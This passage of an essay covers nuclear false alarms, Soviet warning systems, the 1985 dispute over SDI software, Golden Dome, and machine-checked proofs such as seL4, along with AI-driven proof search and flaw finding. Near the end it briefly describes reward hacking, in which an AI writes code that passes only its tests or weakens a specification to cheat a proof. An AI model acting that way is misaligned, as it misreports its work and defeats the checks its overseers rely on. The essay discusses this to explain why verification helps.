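Other Soviet incidents suggest that his scepticism was common. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised a mistake. The same scepticism could lead crews to ignore a real order, which they must carry out if the "always" half of the always/never dilemma is to hold. People also caused false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode while showing the equipment to a senior party official,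 without telling headquarters. An alarm about a missile attack from China reached the General Staff, and officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed missiles were due to land.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula correctly detected a research rocket that scientists had launched from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. The rocket, a Black Brant XII, climbed to about 1,500 kilometres and was much larger than anything previously launched from the site.

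The radar could measure the rocket's path but not its purpose. One fear was that an American submarine had fired a single missile to explode high above Russia and blind its radars, with the main attack to follow. Petrov's reasoning would not have helped, because such an attack would begin with a lone missile.

Norway had announced the launch in advance. Podvig thinks the radar operators, and perhaps their command centre, never received the notice. The usual account is that the Russian Foreign Ministry had the notice but failed to pass it to the military. A better radar would not have fixed this, and a computer that compared each track with a list of announced launches could have done so only if somebody had put the rocket on the list. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

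The incident became famous because President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that connects the president to the command system. Many accounts treat this as the only time a head of state has activated one in response to a possible attack. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used it. No well-informed and disinterested source has confirmed that he did, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the suitcase to him the day after the launch. If the suitcase was in use, standard procedure would have allowed Yeltsin and the military leaders to send only the preliminary command, and no account claims that they did.

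### RYaN, a computer to predict an attack

Satellites and radars can only detect missiles that are already flying. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, began a programme to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. Its name, RYaN, abbreviates the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The National Security Archive (2018) has published speeches in which the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, explained the reasons for it to his officers. A historical study by the CIA (1997) judged that the fears behind the programme were largely genuine, although some Western observers took it for propaganda. The senior Soviet commanders of the 1980s had lived through Germany's surprise invasion in 1941.

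RYaN was in effect an attempt to calculate how likely an attack was at a given moment, which Petrov had to judge for himself. Agents were to watch for signs that a Western government was preparing for war. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* lists many of these signs from East German files. They included unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials suddenly leaving dinners and receptions, large blood drives, museums closing to move their collections to safety, big transfers of money to banks in neutral countries and the mass slaughter of livestock.

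Historians disagree about how far the KGB had got with its computer model. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) described a special KGB unit that ran a computer model of the balance of power between the Soviet Union and the United States. The model was meant to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak by comparison that striking first might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's findings that the model used more than 40,000 weighted elements and that the Soviets were "highly dependent" on it during the war scare.

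Miles used the archives of the Soviet Union's allies and found that RYaN was much less finished. The KGB had housed it in a research institute, and its planners called it a "multi-year, complex scientific investigation" into using computers for intelligence analysis. In October 1983 the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions had not yet been made. The planners did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, considered RYaN a waste of time.

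Both accounts may be partly right. The KGB already had a program that modelled the long-term balance of power, which is a different task from scoring signs of an imminent attack. In early 1981 the KGB used this program, written several years earlier, to produce an estimate that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. It could have kept running that kind of model while the attack-warning system was still being designed.

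Nobody had ever observed a country preparing a nuclear attack, so there was no evidence for how much the warning system should count a full car park or a blood drive. Analysts had to guess. Adding up thousands of these guesses would give a precise number but not necessarily a reliable one, and more computing power would not have solved this problem.

The data were no better. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that KGB stations abroad had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Most of the listed signs have innocent causes. If each of the 292 indicators had a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary week (an invented figure), agents who reported everything they saw would send Moscow about 15 signs of war a week in peacetime. If Moscow took these seriously and told its agents to watch harder, they would find more, and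 the count would rise even though nothing had changed in the West. PFIAB called this a "self-reinforcing cycle".

Reports from many capitals would share a cause, the instruction to look for such signs, though they might look like independent confirmation. A well-designed program could correct for some of this if it had a long record of how often each sign appeared in normal times, but not from the alarming reports alone.

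### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. Gordievsky later said that on 8 or 9 November the KGB sent its stations an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases. He concluded that Moscow feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. According to many later accounts, RYaN raised the alarm and the world came close to nuclear war.

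Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, identifies several features that set the exercise apart from a routine drill. It came at the end of a larger series of manoeuvres in which 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Commanders moved to alternative war headquarters, and staff practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some participants mistakenly called B-52 bomber flights "strikes". Several of these features matched the KGB's list of indicators that Soviet agents had orders to look for.

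Miles argues that a resemblance to the list is not evidence of a scare. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and told their superiors it did not reflect NATO's real intentions. A spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, spent its next meeting on domestic business, and Mikhail Gorbachev, a member, said the exercise had never come up. The Soviet side also ended its alert on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its nuclear phase, when a command that feared an attack would have been least likely to do so.

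No researcher has found Gordievsky's telegram. Miles thinks agents most likely passed on baseless rumours about the exercise, as their orders required, and Gordievsky took the result as a sign of panic in Moscow. If so, RYaN's reporting rules misled a Western spy and, through him, Western governments.

The evidence also looks broader than it is, because the testimony of an American general and a presidential board goes back in large part to one defector, Gordievsky. The general, Leonard Perroots, was the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe. During the exercise he noticed that Soviet forces had raised their readiness, and he advised against doing the same. He said there was "insufficient evidence to justify increasing our real alert posture". Years later he came to believe that war had been very close, and his warnings led to the PFIAB investigation. But according to War on the Rocks'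 *When the world's at stake* (2021), he changed his mind because of Gordievsky's report, not because of any new information about what Soviet forces had done.

The sceptics' evidence is also incomplete. The KGB's archives are closed to most historians, so Miles had to rely on the files of Soviet allies and the memories of retired officials, who had reasons to play down any panic. In 2021, after his article appeared, the US State Department released documents according to which the Soviet 4th Air Army had begun loading nuclear warheads onto aircraft. So some commanders were probably worried enough to take precautions. There is still no good evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first, or that a computer's output prompted anyone to act.

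### Perimeter

The Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, but the first explosions might kill everyone with the authority to retaliate. Part of the solution was Perimeter, which Podvig describes as a way to get a launch order through after such an attack. Special command missiles would carry the order to the missile silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

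A reserve command post could give the order only if three conditions were met. The leaders had to have already sent the preliminary command, which they did not do in normal times. Nuclear explosions had to be confirmed. And the post had to establish that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

According to Podvig, this system never operated fully automatically, although Western writers often call it the Dead Hand and describe a machine that would have fired by itself. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation and decide, though how much freedom the crew of the reserve post had is unknown. Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s. They would have switched it on during a crisis and told the enemy, hoping to deter an attack on the leadership, but the idea did not win enough support. Some have since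 proposed a fully automatic system for the United States.

The argument in Perimeter's favour is that it made waiting safer. A leader who expects to die in the first strike, and whose country cannot retaliate without him, has to decide at once whether to trust an alarm. With Perimeter, he could send the preliminary command and wait. The reserve post could not fire if there were no explosions, as would be the case in a false alarm, but retaliation would follow a real attack even if he was dead. Eisenhower's instructions of 1957 addressed the same danger, but Perimeter also required physical evidence of an attack.

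This argument is good but incomplete. It shows that automation can sometimes give people more time to think, but two of the conditions are not independent. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, even an accidental one, could both destroy the leadership and confirm a nuclear detonation. If it happened during a crisis, after the preliminary command had gone out, every condition would be met. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have assumed a single explosion was an accident and chosen not to retaliate. If the leaders were dead, that choice would have fallen to the crew of the reserve post, and a fully automatic system would have had no crew to make it.

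Secrecy also limited the benefits. The Soviet Union did not try to explain its launch procedures to the United States, and an enemy that does not know retaliation is assured may still be tempted to strike the leadership. The benefit also disappears if leaders stop waiting before they launch. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on receipt of "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks this provision may be meant mainly to keep adversaries guessing, but that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

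The engineers who designed the Soviet command system aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision. No practical amount of testing could confirm a probability that small, and exercises could not reproduce the nuclear attack they built Perimeter for.

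## The 1985 dispute over software for missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His call led to a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Like the engineers of Perimeter, its researchers could not rehearse the war their system was for. In 1985 computer scientists began to argue publicly about whether anyone could write software for such a defence and have good reason to trust it.

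### What the software had to do

A defender has three chances to stop a long-range missile, as the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) explains. The first is the few minutes while its rocket burns, when the missile is hot, fragile and easy to see. The missile then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, and the second chance is the 20 to 30 minutes they spend coasting through space. The last comes when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, and may last only 40 seconds. SDI's planners wanted to attack in all three phases, with weapons on satellites and on the ground.

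The software had to detect launches, calculate where each missile was going, tell warheads from decoys, choose a weapon for each target and check whether the shot had worked. In *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment expected the software to track hundreds of thousands of objects and decide how to attack thousands of them with little or no human help. People would decide when to activate the system, and computers would then choose the targets. The planned space weapons could not damage anything on the ground, so a mistaken shot would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, and the greater danger was that the defence would fail during a real attack.

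### Parnas's six premises

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, sat on the panel that advised SDI's managers on computing. He resigned in June 1985 and enclosed with his letter eight short essays, which were later published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He had no general objection to weapons research and said his reasons were technical.

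The essays first explain why software is less reliable than other engineering products. In an amplifier, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can test a few cases and trust the ones in between. In a program, changing one digit can completely change the behaviour, and there are far too many cases to test. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cites a calculation that testing a pocket calculator on every addition of two eight-digit numbers, at one sum a second, would take about 1.3 billion years. Most dependable programs became dependable through use, as people ran into errors and programmers corrected them.

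Parnas then gave six reasons why SDI's software would be harder to trust than any earlier program.

The programmers would not know exactly what targets the software would face. A program that aims weapons relies on assumptions about how targets move and how they appear to a sensor. The Soviet Union could make those assumptions wrong by changing its warheads and decoys, even on the day of the battle, leaving the software with subtle but fatal errors.

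The programmers also would not know which parts of the system would still be working. Engineers can write software that copes with broken components, but Parnas had seen this succeed only when experience had shown which failures to expect, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold while an enemy was attacking the system itself.

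No test could reproduce the battle in which missile-defence software would be used. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software requires ground tests and then flights in near-combat conditions, and errors still turn up in combat.

A missile battle would also be over before anyone could repair the software. Programmers had fixed other military software in the field. The Navy flew them to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

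The computers would have to meet strict deadlines under a workload set by the enemy. Programmers normally plan for the heaviest possible load, but here they could not predict it.

Finally, the program would be larger than any before it. It would have to connect many sensors and weapons, most with complex software of their own. Separate teams would keep changing these sensors and weapons for years.

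Parnas concluded that engineers would never be able to believe "with any confidence" that they had succeeded. This is a claim about evidence, not only about errors, which many useful programs contain. The lack of a realistic test is the most important premise, because a long series of realistic tests would gradually expose the errors that the other five difficulties caused.

### Why he did not expect better tools to help

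Parnas wrote separate essays on three technologies that might have seemed to offer a solution. In the essay on artificial intelligence, he distinguished two meanings of the term. Some people used it for any program that solved a problem that had previously required human intelligence. He admired some of this work but found no common method in it that SDI could use. Others meant programs made of rules of thumb, which researchers collected by asking experts how they worked. Parnas considered these programs dangerous because the experts' rules were incomplete and inconsistent, programmers added a new rule whenever the old ones failed, and nobody could predict the next failure. For SDI there might not even be experts to ask, since he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

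Most AI now learns from examples, so it does not need rules written by an expert. But nobody has recordings of an all-out missile attack, with an enemy's real decoys, to train it on. Parnas's complaint about unpredictability also still applies, because developers improve these systems largely by trial and error and cannot say in advance which unfamiliar input will cause a mistake.

Automatic programming meant that a person would describe what a program should do and a computer would write it. Parnas noted that since the 1940s people had used the phrase for each new programming language that spared them some detail. Such languages had made software more reliable, and he expected further gains to be modest. AI systems that write programs have since far exceeded that forecast. He also objected that nobody had the information to write a trustworthy description of SDI's task, and that objection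 still holds. If the description is wrong about the enemy's decoys, the program will be wrong too.

Parnas made a similar point about formal verification, which he called program verification. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that performed neat mathematical tasks. Only one had tried to show that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and its assumptions were extremely unrealistic. Engineers have since verified much larger programs. But a specification for SDI might be wrong or incomplete, and Parnas did not know what a proof would mean in that case.

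### The case for a looser design

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, disagreed with him. In its December 1985 report, it concluded that engineers could develop the necessary computers and software within several years, provided they designed the whole defence to keep the software simple.

The contractors whose plans the panel reviewed had instead arranged the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an extra that would cost less than 5% of the total. The panel also objected to a single, tightly coordinated system with a complete picture of the battle. It proposed small groups of satellites that would share detailed data among themselves and pass only summaries upwards, much as an army's commander-in-chief does not direct every soldier. A satellite might need new data about nearby missiles every hundredth of a second, but it could wait much longer for data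 about missiles beyond its range.

Loose coordination wastes ammunition, because two satellites may fire at the same missile. The panel's preliminary simulations suggested that satellites choosing their own targets during the boost phase would need about 20% more shots than perfectly coordinated ones. The panel accepted this waste because it made the software easier to test. If the groups worked independently, engineers could test one and infer how the whole defence would perform. Planners already reason this way about nuclear missiles, which nobody has fired all at once. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners expect about the same proportion to hit in a war, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's.

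This is a good answer to Parnas's point about size but only a partial answer to his point about testing. Suppose a defence has 100 groups, each with an 80% chance of working. If they fail independently, about 80 will work, and there is almost no chance that fewer than 60 will. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that all the groups share a wrong assumption about Soviet decoys, which would make the whole defence fail. Tests based on the same assumption would not reveal the error. The panel wanted different suppliers to build different parts, which would protect against an error in one company's code but not against mistaken intelligence that every company had used.

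The groups would still have to coordinate to some extent while the warheads coasted through space, sharing out targets so that too many warheads did not reach any one area. The panel admitted that this would be difficult to test directly and that engineers would have to rely on simulations.

The panel, like Parnas, expected errors in the software, saw no way to test it at full scale short of war, and warned against expecting a "magic bullet" from AI, automatic programming or verification. Part of the dispute was about what the defence was for. Parnas judged SDI against Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete, which required great confidence that the defence would work. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less sure of success.

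### Other computer scientists who thought it feasible

Charles Seitz, who had put the panel's report into its final form, debated Parnas in 1985. Bowyer (2002) later based teaching material on safety-critical software on their presentations. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, took Seitz's side. In a draft of July 1985, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but Parnas had argued that nobody could write a specification worth proving the software against. In December McCarthy drafted a *Statement on SDI* (1985) in answer to colleagues who opposed the programme because they thought nobody could make its software reliable enough. In it he conceded that systems had failed in the space program.

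Solomon Buchsbaum, a senior executive at AT&T Bell Laboratories, told the Senate that engineers had already demonstrated most or all of the essential features in comparable systems on the ground. His main example was the American telephone network, which was huge, largely automatic and very reliable.

OTA tested this comparison against seven features of dependable systems. The telephone network had all of them, including heavy use, a predictable environment, stable requirements and failures with minor consequences. SDI lacked five, and OTA could not yet judge whether it would have the other two, a simple design and disciplined development. People who designed and maintained AT&T's switching systems also disagreed with Buchsbaum. They wrote to Congress that new equipment rarely worked reliably when first connected to the network, despite rigorous tests. The telephone company could reroute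 calls while it fixed the fault, but SDI would probably be used in earnest only once.

### What the Office of Technology Assessment concluded

Parnas and Seitz both sat on the advisory panel for OTA's study. OTA found a "significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the defence would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined a catastrophic failure as the loss of at least 90% of the system's performance. It also thought the software might fail the more realistic peacetime tests.

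Simulations could not remove this doubt. OTA found it hard to see how engineers would collect the real data needed to check a simulation of mass launches, nuclear explosions and the enemy's choice of countermeasures. Adding backups was not a simple solution either, because a backup could itself cause a failure. Before an early space shuttle launch, the backup flight program could not synchronise with the four main computers, and NASA had to postpone the flight by a day. NORAD's line-checking message had similarly caused a false alarm.

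OTA was also less enthusiastic than the Eastport panel about loose coordination. Nobody had released the analysis behind the figure of 20%. A group that receives no data from its neighbours must track more objects and may have to identify decoys by itself, which makes its software more complex. Sharing only a little data would not simplify the software much, because reliable communication requires nearly the same software for a little data as for a lot.

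The satellites themselves were vulnerable. The Soviet Union could fire nuclear-armed missiles straight up at them, hidden among decoys, and OTA thought this would probably cripple an early version of the defence. It could also attack while the United States was still putting the satellites into orbit. If both countries had such defences in space, each might gain much by shooting first at the other's. OTA found that SDI's managers had not seriously studied that situation.

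SDI's managers replied that they could protect the satellites and manage the software problems. They pointed out that the United States had deployed Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis ship defences without complete system tests. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* also said that OTA was wrong to call the software unreliable and the communications links easy to jam. OTA accepted that an unproven defence might still deter an attack, because Soviet leaders could not be certain it would fail. But it thought the United States would not want to base a major change in nuclear strategy on a system it had little confidence in.

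Outsiders could not fully check OTA's work because the Defense Department refused to release three chapters on countermeasures and survivability. The public could read the chapters' main conclusions but not the supporting analysis.

### Which premises depended on the tools of 1985

Parnas's premise about size has weakened most. AI can now write and test code much faster than the teams he had in mind, and proof tools can rule out many errors in the parts engineers can specify. Faster computers also make real-time deadlines easier to meet, although an attacker still decides how many objects to launch. Designers could also run far more simulated battles, with an AI inventing attacks as the Eastport panel wanted human "red teams" to do.

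The premise about repairs has weakened a little. An AI might find and correct an error within minutes, but the defence would then be running untested software.

Better tools do not stop an enemy from changing its weapons or damaging the network, and they do not make a full test possible. An attacker can also use AI to design decoys. Engineers could run a million simulated battles and learn a great deal about how their program behaves if their assumptions are right, but they would learn very little about whether real decoys will look like the simulated ones.

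### Golden Dome

In May 2025 President Trump announced plans for Golden Dome, a missile defence for the whole United States. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) describes a network of new and existing sensors and weapons from several armed services, connected by command-and-control software that nine companies are helping to develop. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, says the design is based on "disaggregation". That sounds like the Eastport panel's advice, but the Pentagon has not published the design, so outsiders cannot tell how independent the parts would be.

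General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, wants AI to speed up decisions in the command-and-control system, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. The AI would be an adviser to the operators if people still approved its choices, and a component of the defence if they did not. Faster decisions would help with the deadlines that worried Parnas, but would not help the system recognise a decoy unlike any in its training data.

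The first two large tests concentrated on the software and on new links between sensors and weapons. One took place in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Testing the software this early avoids the mistake that the Eastport panel found in the contractors' 1985 plans. Such tests can show that messages arrive on time and that equipment from different services works together, but they cannot reproduce a mass attack in which the enemy uses unfamiliar decoys and destroys parts of the network.

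Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the software could later go to American forces overseas. They might use it against actual missiles and correct the errors they found, which is how the telephone network became dependable. But experience with small regional attacks would be only a partial guide to how the software would perform in a large attack on the United States.

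Gibson plans bigger and more complex tests over the next year, if Congress pays for them. In August 2026 Guetlein warned there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress gave it priority (Novelly, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, 2026). In November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said work was continuing with money already committed from the 2026 budget (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

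Independent organisations have estimated that Golden Dome could cost more than $1 trillion, compared with the official figure of $180 billion. Independent scrutiny of its testing is less assured. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut back the Pentagon's independent testing office in 2025, partly because it planned to oversee Golden Dome's tests, according to sources quoted in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025). Guetlein has called the first tests very promising but has given few details.

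## Software with machine-checked proofs, and what AI adds

Engineers have proved far larger programs correct than the ones Parnas knew of in 1985, and AI is reducing the work such proofs take. A proof covers every input a program could receive, so it suits software that has to work the first time, provided people have chosen the right property to prove.

### A two-key rule, proved and still unsafe

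Suppose two officers, A and B, each have a key to a box that sends a launch signal. The rule is that the box must never send the signal unless both officers have turned their keys. The program keeps track of three facts, all false at the start: whether A has turned a key (a), whether B has (b), and whether the signal has gone out (launched). It responds to three events, where ":=" means "becomes":

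```
A turns key:          a := true
B turns key:          b := true
Someone hits button:  if a and b, then launched := true
```

The specification is one condition that must hold at every moment:

if launched, then a and b

Nobody could test this fully, because the events can come in any order and any number. There are about 3.5 billion sequences of exactly 20 events. The proof takes four short steps. At the start, launched is false, so the condition holds. If it holds at some moment, any of three events could come next. If A turns the key, a becomes true and nothing else changes, which cannot break the condition. The same goes for B. If someone hits the button, launched becomes true only when a and b are already true. Since no event can break the condition, it holds after any number of events.

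A computer can check each of these steps. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the last step would fail, and a good tool would show how A could turn a key, someone could press the button, and the signal would go out without B.

The correct program is still dangerous. Suppose A turns the key during a test on Monday, and B does the same on Thursday. Anyone who then presses the button sends the launch signal, although the two officers never agreed to launch. This happens because the program never sets the variable a back to false, and the specification did not require it to. An engineer could add a rule that both keys must be turned within two seconds of each other, then prove a new program against the longer specification. One person with both keys could still satisfy it by turning them quickly, because the box has no way to identify who is turning a key.

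The rule also covers only the "never" half of the always/never dilemma. A program that ignored the button would satisfy the rule. To cover the "always" half, the engineer would have to add that the signal goes out when both officers have turned their keys and someone presses the button.

### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system controls the processor and memory for every other program, so an attacker who takes over the kernel controls the whole computer. In 2009 an Australian research group, Trustworthy Systems, completed a proof for a small kernel called seL4. The kernel's main purpose is to keep programs apart, so that a faulty or hostile one can interfere with the others only where the system's designers have allowed it.

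Trustworthy Systems says the kernel has 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of processor-specific assembly code. The original proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the assembly and the start-up code. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of C. People wrote it by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked it. The whole project took about 25 person-years, with roughly 12 spent on verifying the kernel itself and most of the rest on tools and libraries of proofs.

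The 2009 proof established that the C code does only what its specification allows. seL4's developers have since proved that the binary code, which the processor runs, matches the C, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translated it. They also proved that the specification implies the security properties they wanted. A similar check of whether the two-key rule guarantees that two people agreed would have exposed the problem with Monday and Thursday.

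The proof still rests on assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* presents the list of them as a strength, because anyone deciding whether to trust the kernel can examine a few specific points instead of thousands of lines of code. The proof assumes, for example, that the assembly code for entering and leaving the kernel is correct and that the hardware works as its manual describes. The developers at Trustworthy Systems also warn that users may expect behaviour "not captured by the properties proved so far".

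Some evidence suggests that proofs of this kind hold up in practice. seL4's website quotes a study that used a tool called Csmith to look for programs that C compilers translated wrongly. One of the compilers, CompCert, came with a correctness proof. As of early 2011, its development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no such errors, after about six years of processor time.

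The main obstacle was cost. In an older estimate, Trustworthy Systems put the cost of verified, high-assurance software at $200 to $400 a line. NORAD's 427M system had more than 10 million instructions, so if each had cost as much as a line of verified code, the system would have cost $2 billion to $4 billion. Engineers have therefore tended to verify a small core and rely on it to contain the rest of the software.

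### A helicopter under attack

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, tested this approach from 2012 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Kathleen Fisher, the programme's founding manager, explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers first tried their tools on a small quadcopter that all of them could study. Specialists then applied the tools to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

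DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers to attack both aircraft. When the project began, the red team could take over the systems remotely, according to DARPA (2025). The developers of the new software then gave the red team their designs, source code and analysis, so the test did not depend on secrecy.

*Cyber-defense software in the real world* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2019) describes the hardest test, an attack on the helicopter's mission computer in mid-flight. The attackers used rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect safe flight. In 2013 the red team had broken into the helicopter's original software. The difference suggests that separation kept the hostile code from endangering the aircraft.

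In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacking conference and invited attendees to attack it. Gernot (2021), writing for the seL4 team, reports that they failed. A short public contest adds only a little to the earlier tests, because a government could spend years planning an attack.

Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, one of the contractors, made a much stronger claim in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), saying the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". That claim is too broad, because a proof can rule out only particular kinds of attack on particular components, and only if its assumptions hold. The in-flight test supports this narrower claim, which is still impressive.

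Engineers can also use a verified kernel to contain unverified software. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports that its team in PROVERS, a later DARPA programme, ran existing, unmodified software for a group of surveillance drones on top of seL4 in a simulation that included real hardware. A military could protect old equipment this way without rewriting everything, although errors inside the old software would remain.

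### Proofs written by AI

A proof can take years to find, but a computer can check it quickly with a fairly small program. This makes proof-writing an unusually safe use of AI. If a language model tries 10,000 proofs and 9,999 are wrong, the checker rejects the wrong ones. Engineers can therefore use a proof without trusting the model that wrote it, as long as they trust the checker and the specification.

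An AI that learns by passing tests may write code that works only on those tests, which researchers call reward hacking. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the software engineer David Dalrymple argues that a proof is much harder to cheat because it has to cover every case. The AI could still cheat by weakening the specification, so people need to control that part.

By late 2026 AI systems were producing long machine-checked proofs of new mathematical results, many of them in Lean, a proof checker comparable to Isabelle. Checkers of this kind can also verify programs. But while a mathematician usually starts with an exact statement to prove, someone verifying software for a warning centre or a power station first has to work out what that statement should be.

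AI also writes unverified code very quickly. Nora Ammann directs a British research programme on verification that Dalrymple founded. Her May 2026 plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, cites a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself. The test's designers estimated that human engineers would need two to 17 weeks. The toolkit is about twice the size of the verified part of seL4, which took years. Ammann worries that people's ability to check software has not kept up with AI's ability to write it, and that the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled badly with its size.

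Companies are beginning to sell AI proof search. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports that a London startup raised $2.2 million for a tool that looks for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. That is a small sum. At the old prices, it would have paid for about ten lines of high-assurance code a day for two or three years.

DARPA has also sponsored AI tools for designing military equipment that is secure from the start. In its Symbiotic Design programme, described in iHLS's *This Technology will Secure Digital Weapons*, engineers would enter requirements and a preliminary blueprint, and the software would propose designs for components and test how they worked together. Errors often appear when separate teams combine their parts, so testing combinations early could catch faults like the line-check message at NORAD. The announcement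 describes the programme's aims but gives no measurements of whether the resulting designs are more secure.

### Searching for flaws

Most software in use has no formal specification, so there is nothing to prove it against. AI can still search it for flaws. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, tested systems that had to find and repair security flaws without human help.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the final in August 2025. Seven teams' systems worked on their own for about 143 hours on 53 projects based on widely used open-source software. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in credit for language models. The organisers planted most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old bugs but making them new so the models could not have seen them in training.

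Five of the teams combined fuzzing, which means running a program on many inputs until something goes wrong, with language models. The models read the code, suggested where a flaw might be, and wrote an input to trigger it. To prove that a flaw was real, a system had to submit an input that caused a crash or other abnormal behaviour.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results, which the agency later corrected because it had miscounted the planted flaws:

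| | Flaws present | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Real | unknown | 18 | 11 |

Together, the systems repaired 68% of the planted flaws, or 80% of those they found. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair, and each task cost about $152. The software also contained real flaws that the organisers had not planted. CyberScoop reports that the systems repaired 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C, the language used for seL4 and much other low-level software.

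The systems went through 54 million lines of code in six days, whereas the Australian group spent years on the few thousand lines of seL4. But a search for flaws produces a different kind of evidence from a proof. All seven systems missed nine planted flaws, and the organisers knew this only because they had planted them. Nobody knows how many real flaws remain. AI models have improved a great deal since 2025 and would probably find more, but an unsuccessful search would still not prove that none were left.

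Repairs are also harder to judge than flaws. The organisers ran each repair against every flaw-triggering input that any team had found, and required the program to keep working. A repair could pass and still fail on an input that no team had tried. The organisers also scored leniently to encourage experiments. A team that got half of its submissions on a challenge wrong lost only 6% of its score for that challenge. An operator of a weapons-control computer could not accept an error rate anywhere near 50%.

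### Repairing too much at once

In November 2026 a series of outages hit American government agencies, banks, communications and aviation. *AI May Be Breaking Everything Because It's Finding Too Many Things* (Gil, 2026) cites a *Washington Sun* report that Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency had told members of Congress the cause was a rush to fix flaws that AI had discovered. A congressional official said that people were making more repairs at once "than the system was designed for".

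The public evidence that AI played a part is weaker than the evidence for the rush itself. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) describes a hearing at which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and other officials repeatedly blamed the outages on patching, which means installing software repairs. They did not say that AI had found the flaws, though several lawmakers did, including Senator Mark Warner. The officials had no evidence that cyberattacks were responsible, and Clayton called the incidents unrelated to one another.

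Patching more slowly also has risks, since attackers can use AI to find the same flaws. Representative Jim Himes accepted that faster patching might cause more outages but still considered the pace vital. At a missile-warning centre, an unpatched flaw could let an enemy plant false data, but a faulty patch could stop the centre from detecting missiles even without an attack. If operators installed that patch on the main computer and its backup on the same day, both could fail together. They could patch the backup first and watch it for a while, although this would leave the main computer exposed a little longer.

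Proof could make this choice easier. If engineers could prove that the repaired program behaved exactly like the old one except on the inputs an attacker would use, they could install it sooner. They would not need a full specification, because the old program would serve as most of it. The installation could still fail.

### Proposals to prove things about the world

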